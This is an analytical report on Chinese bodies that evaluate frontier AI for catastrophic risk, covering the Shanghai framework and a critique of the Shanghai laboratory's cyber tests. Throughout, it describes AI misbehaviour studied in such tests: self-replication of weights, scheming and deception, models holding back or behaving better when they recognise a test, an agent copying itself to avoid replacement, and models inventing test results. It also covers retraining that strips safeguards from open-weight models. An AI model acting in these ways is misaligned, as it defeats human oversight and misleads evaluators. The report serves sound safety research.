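# Chinese capacity to test frontier AI models for catastrophic risks

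## What is frontier risk evaluation, and who does it in China?

Frontier risk evaluation is the testing of frontier AI models for abilities and behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. They also look for early signs of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control.

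Governments took up this work in late 2023, when Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and, controversially, invited China. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies whose staff test models for dangerous abilities. A Chinese counterpart appeared fifteen months later, as a coalition that does no testing of its own (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

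Chinese developers had moved faster. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed Chinese systems could compete with the best in the world. Like many Chinese models, it was open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters, run them and modify them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the useful time to find any dangerous abilities is before then. For Chinese models, the people best placed to look are mostly in China.

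### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do without being told to. A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model's refusals and filters still prevent misuse when a user is determined to get round them.

A model with dangerous capabilities may still be safe to offer as a hosted service if its safeguards work well. But people who download an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. For such models, a good safeguard result offers limited reassurance, and the capability result matters more.

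*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, pose advanced cyber threats or show some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The report says some developers use similar procedures to check whether models deceive people and undermine control. It treats testing safeguards, and testing whether a model's aims match its makers' intentions, as separate work with separate methods.

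Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. Testers need it because a single attempt seldom shows the best a model can do. If a model breaks into a practice server on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries once will usually record a failure, but one who makes twenty independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). A patient attacker could make that many attempts too. The success rate per attempt may also rise if the model has a command line, a search tool and some worked examples.

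This is why a low score is hard to interpret. Either the model or the test may be weak. A high score is easier to interpret because the testers watched the model succeed, provided that the answers had not leaked into its training data. For example, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to test cyberattack skills on networks of several machines with real defences. None of the seven frontier models they tried got past defences such as web application firewalls, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that both reports on the field and tests models. The researchers concluded that the models available at the time posed no significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion depends on how well they elicited the models' abilities, and it may not hold for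 newer models.

A model's abilities alone do not determine how much harm it would add. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 30 in 100 amateurs complete a step of a dangerous procedure with a model's help, and 25 in 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points. The 30 per cent figure alone would overstate the model's effect. Measuring uplift properly requires a comparison group, and in biology it may also require a laboratory and months of work. Most evaluators therefore use question sets and simulated tasks, which are cheaper but provide less evidence of what a real person could do.

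Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make results misleading. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which spoils a propensity evaluation, or hold back its skills, which spoils a capability evaluation. Better elicitation does not automatically fix this, because an elaborate test can be easier to recognise.

What an evaluation can find also depends on when testers get the model and how much access they have. Pre-release access lets outside evaluators test a model before the public has it, while the developer can still fix faults or withhold it. An evaluator who can switch off the model's refusals, read its reasoning or train it further will learn more than one who can only send questions through the same paid service as any customer. Chinese evaluators can inspect and modify open-weight models without asking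 permission, but unless the developer gives them early access, they can do so only after release, when a warning can no longer stop the model from spreading. For closed foreign models, they depend on the access that companies sell or choose to share.

### What a capable tester needs

Technical capacity for this work means skilled staff, sound methods, subject expertise in biology, chemistry and cyber security, computing power, access to models, and independence. An organisation can be strong in some of these and weak in others. For example, a strong machine-learning group may write an excellent test harness but lack the microbiologist needed to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. Like developers, evaluators can need a lot of computing power. Testing 20 models on 100 tasks, with 20 attempts at each task, takes 40,000 runs, and a single run of a long cyber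 exercise can last for hours.

Independence belongs among the technical items because an evaluation has to produce findings that other people can rely on. Even a highly skilled tester has a reason to test leniently or publish selectively if its funder, client or employer built the model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the test was lenient.

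### The bodies that run tests

No single Chinese organisation is responsible for evaluating frontier risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (mid-2026 or later) lists ministries, security agencies and the military among those with a stake in the work, and concludes that China still lacks a frontier risk evaluator with clear powers. It also finds that no US institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation.

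Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, so an *anquan* evaluation can mean very different things. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese bodies test for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. A large testing programme may therefore include little testing for frontier risks.

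The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to combining all the elements of frontier risk evaluation in one institution. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled it at the World AI Conference in July 2020 (He 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). It has state backing, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest 2024) singled it out as a promising partner for foreign safety institutes in technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. The laboratory runs tests itself. It contributed to PACEbench and produced SALAD-Bench, which includes more than 200 questions on matters such as biological and chemical harm, malware and the management of critical infrastructure. It also worked with Concordia AI to write the Shanghai framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model's risks are unacceptable.

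The Shanghai AI Laboratory's weak point as an evaluator is independence, because it also develops AI and describes its mission as advancing the state of the art. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that in March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a dedicated working group and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. The appointment gives people who have run frontier tests a role in writing national standards, but it also concentrates a good deal of influence in one laboratory.

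The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed laboratory, also runs safety evaluations. The United States has placed it on the Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions, and the listing may deter foreign partners.

Concordia AI is the main tester outside the state. Its founder, Brian Tse, told the podcast Cognitive Revolution, in *Chinese AI*, that he consulted for OpenAI in about 2019, then returned to Beijing and started the organisation while working with the Beijing Academy on an early set of AI ethics principles. This suggests it began around 2020. It is a certified social enterprise, and in 2024 it declared that no government or political group funded it. For years it mainly advised others and brought them together, and it still takes part in standards committees, helps AI companies draw up safety frameworks and hosts international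 forums. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its work on international governance, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Concordia AI later began regular testing with a public platform that has scored leading Chinese and foreign models for catastrophic risk since late 2025. In spring 2026 it said that it was hiring seven people and that safety testing was among the areas due to grow.

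Concordia AI is independent of the state but has financial ties to industry. In the same 2024 declaration, it disclosed consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It stated that none of this work had any bearing on the report, and there is no sign that the fees have influenced its scores. Still, an organisation that both advises developers and grades their models has a conflict of interest to manage, and readers cannot tell from the disclosure whether any client is among the companies it grades. Its position also matters because much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese testing comes from its own newsletters and surveys.

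The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a municipal body, although its short name suggests a national one. It existed by September 2024, when its director, Zeng Yi, signed *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng 2024). Zeng is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to a Beijing university's website. The institute lists risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards and ethics among its research areas, and says it is building its own safe foundation models. Singer and colleagues write that it "appears to carry out" safety evaluations of Chinese models. In early 2026 the institute released a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an AI agent whose rapid spread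 in China had alarmed the cybersecurity authorities.

University groups supply much of the research talent. In its 2024 survey, Concordia AI counted 11 key groups in frontier AI safety, most of them at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who had guided three or more relevant papers over the previous year. Tse later estimated that about 31 groups had a few AI safety papers, but this is a looser standard, so the two figures do not show a threefold rise. The number of papers per month grew from about six in mid-2023 to nearly 15 by spring 2024.

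Papers are a poor measure of testing capacity, however. The most common topic in that survey was alignment, which means shaping a model's behaviour, and evaluation was one of several others. Some groups do run their own tests. A team at Tianjin University, for instance, built OpenEval, which tests models for tendencies such as power-seeking. Academics have some independence, since they can choose questions that a company would avoid, but their universities' research priorities tend to follow national goals. University presidents are also generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out.

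Technical institutes under the ministries do most of the state's own testing. The most visible is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 but added frontier risks, such as deception and loss of control, only in February 2026. It now invites companies to register their models. In 2026 it planned to run its tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding values the benchmark for its regular updates but notes that CAICT anonymises most of what it reports. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from matching most of the bad results to a model, let alone repeating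 the test.

Other state institutes also have a stake in the field. The vice-chairs of the new TC260 working group come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that TC260 and the emergency response centre both answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The institutes have long experience of information security, but a seat on a standards group is weak evidence that any of them tests whether models can help with bioweapons.

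### The association that represents China abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is the body that foreign officials are most likely to meet and the one that does the least testing. During 2024 several Chinese groups appeared to be bidding to become the national AI safety institute, and websites sprang up that purported to represent one. The eventual answer, which its organisers presented in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, was to include most of the leading contenders. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight founding members:

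- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two think tanks with government ties

The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which department provided the support. In June 2025 they found no sign of dedicated staff, a research team or a separate budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. AI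 Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

The association's public work has consisted of convening meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The association is therefore an obvious contact for a foreign institute that wants to discuss risks with China. To compare test methods, the institute will need the people at CAICT or in the Shanghai laboratory, whom the association can introduce but does not appear to direct.

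China has never belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes. MERICS's *Profile* of the Shanghai laboratory notes that institutes from nine countries and the European Union held the network's first meeting without China in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch of CnAISDA as an attempt to gain a place in the network, whose members had already begun joint testing exercises.

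## How does the Shanghai framework decide that a model is too dangerous?

Test results can settle whether a developer should release a model only once somebody has decided which outcomes are intolerable, what would give warning of them, and what the developer should do when a warning appears. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set out their answers in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework). They published version 1.0 in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026.

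The framework's central idea appeared earlier in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which is named after a graph on which safety and capability rise together along a 45-degree line. The paper proposed a red line for extreme dangers and a yellow line for early warning. A model below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while one above it would need much more rigorous assurance. The paper presented the yellow line as a complement to existing company rules, such as the responsible scaling policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, so the Shanghai framework derives partly from foreign practice.

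In the same month as version 1.0, the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report of tests that applied that version. The "F1.5" also listed on the project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, was a second round of tests, not a new set of rules. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February 2026 in an update of that report.

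*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written as a companion to version 2.0 for open-weight models, describes six stages in version 2.0: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. An earlier edition had the same six parts, according to AI45Lab's own list, *Publications*. Version 2.0 also keeps the red and yellow lines. It has separate red lines for chemical and biological risks, which the 2025 test report treated as one area. The revision appears to have left the basic way of reaching a decision unchanged.

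### Drawing the lines

At the identification stage, analysts sort risks by where the danger comes from. AI45Lab lists four domains:

- **Misuse:** outsiders deliberately exploit a model to do harm.
- **Loss of control:** a model tends to undermine human control. People may also lose control gradually, by overseeing less and less.
- **Accidents:** an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement sets off cascading failures in critical infrastructure.
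- **Systemic risks:** the technology fits badly with existing social, economic and institutional arrangements.

The 2025 tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. The framework also covers accidents, which none of these tests addressed.

The next stage sets the thresholds. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, which the 2025 report describes as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. Testers work almost entirely with yellow lines, because they cannot start an epidemic or black out a city to see whether a model would help. To find that a model had crossed a red line, they would have to argue that the abilities they observed would lead to that outcome in a likely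 setting and with a likely user.

The framework makes that argument through E-T-C analysis, which examines the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The environment includes the systems the model can reach, the people who use it and the oversight they are under. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. Enabling capabilities are the abilities that make the harm possible without extra safeguards. Analysts pay most attention to bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence largely decides whether the harm can happen. In a biological attack, for instance, the bottleneck may be working out why a laboratory procedure failed, since a list of dangerous pathogens is easy to find.

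A model that can exploit software flaws poses much less risk on a sealed practice network than on the open internet under a criminal's direction. Tse and colleagues point out that a new environment can change a model's risk considerably even if its abilities stay the same. A developer who gives a chat model access to a command line therefore needs to analyze its risks again.

### From a test result to a decision

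Testing belongs to the risk analysis stage. Developers should carry out this analysis before they build a model, before they deploy it and again afterwards, to find out whether it has crossed a yellow line. The framework's authors use "risk evaluation" for the stage that follows, in which reviewers decide what the results mean and place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is manageable. The developer can deploy the model routinely and keeps monitoring it.
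- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen the safeguards, obtain authorisation and control the deployment.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

A model's zone can change. Developers add safeguards and reassess the remaining risk, repeating both steps until the risk is acceptable. Two models with equal abilities can therefore end up in different zones if one has better safeguards.

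The mitigation stage covers those protections. For the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, limits on what goes into and comes out of the model via its API (the interface through which other software uses it), and oversight of where and how customers deploy it. These measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers or otherwise controlling access.

The last stage, governance, covers who makes these decisions and who answers for them. Version 2.0's section on internal governance provides for risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability. The committees and boards belong to the company that wants to release the model, so they offer real protection only if they can overrule the people in charge of the launch.

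### One threat worked through

Self-replication is a useful example because the published definitions provide most of what the example needs. It could lead to loss of control, with copies of a model running where nobody can stop them. That outcome would be the red line.

The yellow line would be a scenario on the way there. In the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests, self-replication means that an agent copies its weights, its application code and the software it runs on to another machine, without human supervision, and that the copy works. An E-T-C analysis of this scenario might run as follows:

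| Part of the analysis | What the analyst would look for |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The agent has a command line and can reach other machines, and nobody approves its commands |
| Threat source | The model tends to undermine control, or a user orders it to spread |
| Enabling capability | The agent can move large files, install software and repair whatever goes wrong |

A tester could then give the agent two practice machines. If it moves the files but fails to start the copy, the model would stay in the green zone for this threat. If a working copy appears on the second machine, the model has carried out the warning scenario and would belong in the yellow zone. The red zone would require much more evidence, such as signs that the model would copy itself unprompted outside the practice network and that people could not shut the copies down. In the 2025 tests, most models remained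 green for self-replication and scheming, while some reasoning models were yellow.

Even this fairly concrete case leaves a good deal to judgement. The definition describes a complete, working copy but gives no required success rate. For self-replication, one success in 20 attempts should probably count, because a single surviving copy could make others. Reviewers must also decide how to weigh capability against propensity. An agent that copies itself to avoid being replaced is more alarming than one that does so on command, because it has shown an inclination to replicate as well as the ability.

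### Where the numbers stop

Tests of this kind produce plenty of scores and success rates, but turning a score into a zone is difficult. The 2025 report's overview rates most of its experiments on a six-dot scale. Both cyber tests received two dots, which is green, and persuasion received three, which is yellow. The overview does not give the score at which a model earns a third dot. The researchers assigned no zone to fraud by groups of AI agents, because they thought a model's capabilities alone could not determine the level of a systemic risk.

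For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wrote that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. A three-colour rule is hard to apply to such an uncertain result. A cautious developer would treat "possibly yellow" as yellow and add safeguards, but one in a hurry could argue that nobody had shown its model to be in the yellow zone. In E-T-C terms, the researchers had measured capability but knew too little about who would use the models and in what setting.

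Tse and colleagues openly prefer judgement to a formula, and recommend that developers set thresholds by weighing all the dimensions together, without a separate test for each. This has merit because a fixed score soon goes out of date, and a developer can train a model to stay just below it. But two competent reviewers can look at the same results and choose different zones, and an outsider has no sure way to tell which is right.

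### When nobody can recall the model

Anyone could already download 13 of the 18 models in the 2025 tests. A yellow rating called for controlled deployment, but developers could not impose that on models people were running on their own machines. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models, published the open-weight framework to deal with this problem. It follows the six stages of version 2.0 and identifies the measures at each stage that stop working after release.

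Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them, see how they are used, suspend an abusive user or force anyone to install a fix. Any identity checks or usage monitoring must then come from the platforms that distribute the weights and the businesses that run the model.

The framework distinguishes four kinds of user: ordinary people, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional engineering teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's own developer. An open release reaches all four at once. The least skilled users also benefit from the work of the others, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to run. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the danger of direct misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

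Because of these differences, the framework sets more cautious triggers for open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can assess it with refusals and monitoring in place. An open-weight developer has to assess how capable the model could become if a skilled adversary retrained it. Suppose reviewers put the yellow line at 60 per cent on a test of repairing failed laboratory procedures (the framework sets no such figure). A hosted model that scores 50 per cent is below the line, but an open-weight model that scores 50 per cent as released crosses it if hostile retraining raises the score to 65.

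There is fairly strong evidence for assuming that users can remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. In other work, researchers used as few as ten unrelated training examples to restore dangerous knowledge that leading methods were supposed to make a model forget. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to last much better, because a user cannot reactivate what the model never learned, but someone can still supply the missing information through a search tool. The framework therefore calls on developers to retrain their own models for harm before release and measure the result, and to give auditors full access to the weights.

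Another part of the framework is more permissive. Developers should also estimate marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. A model that exceeds the best closed systems needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at the same level as those systems needs standard tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified testing and industry self-governance.

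The lighter treatment makes sense if dangerous help is already easy to obtain elsewhere. But the owners of the best closed models can block abuse, which nobody can do for a weaker open model. As closed models improve, the lighter treatment could also extend to models that would have caused alarm a year earlier. The framework recognises part of this problem: it warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases and advises developers to review periodically whether the threshold should move.

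### Societal resilience and the missing risk

The open-weight framework adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), to E-T-C. R is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Stronger network defences would raise it, as would requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. A release crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together create more exposure than society can absorb, although neither exposure nor resilience has a unit of measurement.

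The same model can therefore be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. This is realistic because a model that finds software flaws does less damage once defenders have repaired them. Open release can also help defenders, who can adapt a downloaded model and run it on their own systems without sending out sensitive data. This lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than the models and the people who misuse them.

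However, resilience is hard to use as a criterion for release. It refers to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but a public download reaches every country at once, including those with weak hospitals and poorly defended networks. The criterion does not specify whose resilience should count, so a developer that looks mainly at its home market could judge a release to be much safer than a developer that looks at the most exposed places the model will reach.

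The companion leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. It promises to add the risk if such evidence appears. The red lines it takes from version 2.0 still include loss of control, though, and it asks developers to disclose how they monitor a model's hidden reasoning for signs of deception.

The omission is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Tse and colleagues explain at length that developers can no longer monitor or roll back a model once its weights are open, and monitoring and rollback are two of the ways people might regain control of it. They also warn that a model can behave unpredictably after the public retrains it. In the self-replication example, an agent built on an open-weight model could download its own weights, while one built on a closed model would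 first have to obtain weights that the developer guards.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model's inner workings, which may help them find and correct dangerous tendencies, though it is uncertain how this benefit compares with the risks of open release. But the framework classifies misuse risks by the worst that could happen, while it requires evidence for loss of control, and it gives no reason for the difference.

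### Who has to follow it?

The Shanghai framework has no legal force. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have no power to make a company test its models or to stop a launch. The Chinese government has a separate document with a similar name, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It is also non-binding guidance, but a legal scholar told CCTV News, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can use it as a yardstick.

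A voluntary framework matters only if companies adopt it, and there was little evidence of adoption in its first months. Several Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, under which AI developers promised to publish rules for managing severe risks. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated survey by the American evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that had published such policies, none of them Chinese. According to an entry on a Tsinghua University website for the test report, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but the entry doesn't name any of them.

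The 2025 report also did not test whether the framework could stop a model from being released, because all 18 models tested were already available. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and foreign developers. The Shanghai laboratory also builds models, but none of its own were included, so the report does not show how the laboratory applies the rules to itself.

Z.AI's part in the open-weight framework is a step forward, because a leading developer has now put its name to specific advice about when to delay or restrict a release. Developers can release a green-zone model without restrictions, provided that even versions stripped of their safeguards would pose an acceptable risk. They should release a yellow-zone model in stages or limit access to it, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, only the wider community of platforms,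 defenders and users can respond. But these are only recommendations, and Z.AI does not promise in the document to follow them.

The closest example of a model being held back is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, and let vetted security partners examine it in controlled settings first. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This is the staged release that the companion recommends for the yellow zone, and Tse and colleagues use it as their example.

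The GLM-5.3 case is weaker evidence that the framework changed Z.AI's behaviour. The model came out a month after version 2.0 but three months before the companion, so the companion may only describe what Z.AI was already doing. The companion's account of the case does not mention a zone or the test result that would have stopped the release, and Z.AI itself decided when the checks were complete. The state does not seem to have been holding models back either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Z.AI's earlier GLM 5.2 that officials in Beijing did not regard the risk as unacceptable. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of the Shanghai framework.

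## What did the Shanghai laboratory's tests find, and how sound are they?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published two rounds of its own tests under the framework. In the first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), it tested 18 models in seven risk areas and placed none in the red zone. Version 1.5 (February 2026) covered newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese systems, but added tests in only five of the areas. Neither round included the laboratory's own models.

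| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | New tests in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green for all models | Ten newer models in 32 practice environments |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most models | Ten newer models trying to persuade another AI |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Four open-weight models retrained on flawed data |
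| Uncontrolled AI research | Green for all models | Agents that build up memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | A harder scenario, with the 2025 models only |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | None |

Version 1.5 assigns no zones. Liu and colleagues describe the risks as manageable overall, but readers cannot tell whether any newer model has moved from green to yellow, which the framework is meant to determine. In April 2026 AI45Lab still listed version 1.5 as current, and it appears to have run no later round of tests. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, though they are still good evidence of how the laboratory works.

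### The cyber tests

In July 2025 the researchers tested models on CyBench, an existing set of 40 professional-level puzzles from hacking contests. To solve a puzzle, a model has to find a hidden string that proves the break-in worked. DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than the best Claude and OpenAI models at 22.5 per cent. Step-by-step reasoning helped a good deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 17.5 per cent with it switched on and 5 per cent with it off. The fastest human team had finished most of the solved puzzles within 11 minutes, but models also solved one that had taken 42 minutes and one that had taken 132.

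These figures are probably low estimates of what the models could do. Each model had one attempt at each hacking puzzle, with a limit of 30 messages. For GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, the same researchers allowed five attempts and 75 messages. Even strong models ran out of messages on some puzzles, and a real attacker would have let them continue.

The July report also describes a trade-off between capability and safety, but this follows largely from how the researchers scored safety. They defined a model's safety score as one minus its success rate, so a model that solves 25 per cent of the puzzles scores 75 per cent for safety. A more skilled model therefore gets a lower safety score, however reliably it refuses to help actual criminals. The report warns that newer models have lower safety scores for cyber offence, which means that they are better at hacking.

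PACEbench, the laboratory's own cyber test, comes closer to a real attack. The July 2025 edition had 15 tasks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, described an enlarged edition with 32 practice environments, which version 1.5 also uses. The environments fall into four groups:

| Group | What the agent faces | Environments | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One machine with a known flaw | 17 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
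| Blended | Several machines, sometimes including sound ones | 7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Chained | Machines it can reach only by way of others | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 |
| Defended | A flawed website behind an up-to-date firewall | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

An agent has five attempts at each environment, and one success is enough. It must hand in a freshly generated flag, so a model cannot pass by inventing a result, which many models tried to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score in version 1.5:

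0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.335

GPT-5.2 came second with 0.280, and Qwen3-max led the Chinese models with 0.190. The total score is useful for ranking models but has no clear meaning by itself, because it depends on the weights the designers chose. For example, getting past one firewall adds as much as breaking into five or six individual machines.

The published formula gives credit only for completed chains, so with five chains the possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Claude scored 0.133, which the formula can't produce. That is 2/15 rounded, and the five chains contain 15 flaws, so the researchers seem to have counted individual flags, one per flaw. Claude probably captured two flags without finishing a chain, which would fit the finding in version 1.5 that no model completed an attack from end to end.

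Scores from different editions are not comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.417 on the 15-task edition and 0.241 on the enlarged edition, which has 32 environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the same 32 environments, scoring 0.335, but comparing that score with 0.417 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had become worse at hacking.

### Did any model get past the firewalls?

The most important cyber result in version 1.5 is also the least clear, because the text contradicts the table. Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded against any defended target, but in their table Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax-M2.1 each score 0.333 on those targets, which means success against one firewall out of three.

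The table is more likely to be right than the text. All three models' overall scores include the points for the firewall, and without them Claude's total would be only 0.269. The text also shows signs of being reused from earlier work. Its conclusion on cyber offence refers to seven models, as in the PACEbench paper of October 2025, although the new table has ten. Another passage compares simple hints with detailed ones, which the July 2025 tests included but the new design does not. The sentence about firewalls is probably also left over from a time when it was true.

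The discrepancy matters because the firewalls were current versions with no publicly known weaknesses. The PACEbench paper said that beating any of them would mark "a critical leap in capability". It also said that models had yet to cross the "safety red line" of defeating standard defences. That phrase comes from an international appeal, not from the Shanghai framework. If the table is right, three models had crossed that line by early 2026, including MiniMax-M2.1, which can no longer be withdrawn.

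Still, one success in five attempts against one firewall is weak evidence of a general ability. The agent may have found a real way through the firewall or exploited a mistake in how the researchers set up the test. Checking the logs could show which, but version 1.5 does not discuss the successes.

### How hard did the testers push?

PACEbench scores probably understate what the models could do. In October 2025 the researchers tested the same Claude model with two agents, meaning the software that lets a model plan, use tools and track its progress. Their own agent, PACEagent, scored 65 per cent higher than an existing one called CAI. But according to the methods section of version 1.5, the new tests used CAI. Five attempts is also a small number, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would usually fail all five.

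Refusals also complicate the results, and a capability evaluation should remove them as far as possible. During the October tests, GPT-5 and GPT-4o sometimes returned empty plans when the word "attack" appeared often. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero, because of either refusals or a faulty connection, and the researchers classed the result as an outlier. Grok-4 may be a similar case. In version 1.5 it scored 0.012, well below a much less prominent open model with 36 billion parameters, and the researchers offer no explanation.

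For the October paper, the researchers tested smaller models from OpenAI and Google because the flagship versions were too expensive to run. The paper also contains an arithmetic error. It lists GPT-5-mini's total as 0.185, but the model's group scores produce a total of 0.244, slightly above the leader's 0.241.

PACEbench has a human baseline for the single machines, but not for the networks, chains or firewalls. On a Chinese training platform, between about 30 and 86 per cent of the people who tried the single-machine tasks solved them. All the environments use publicly known flaws in web software, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of the solutions. This could raise scores, whereas weak elicitation would lower them.

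One of the main conclusions, that secure machines distract an agent from vulnerable ones, has less support than it seems to. Only two of the seven blended networks contain any secure machines, and the example in the October paper comes from a network where every machine was vulnerable. Agents clearly did worse when they faced several targets at once, but the secure machines may not have been the reason.

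The laboratory also tests defence. In version 1.5, one agent attacked a system while another repaired it, and after five rounds the repairs succeeded in 90 per cent of cases without breaking the service. When the agents cooperated instead, the service ended up broken in as many as 60 per cent of cases. The researchers were right to count such cases separately, because a repair that stops an attack by breaking the website is poor security.

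### Biology and chemistry

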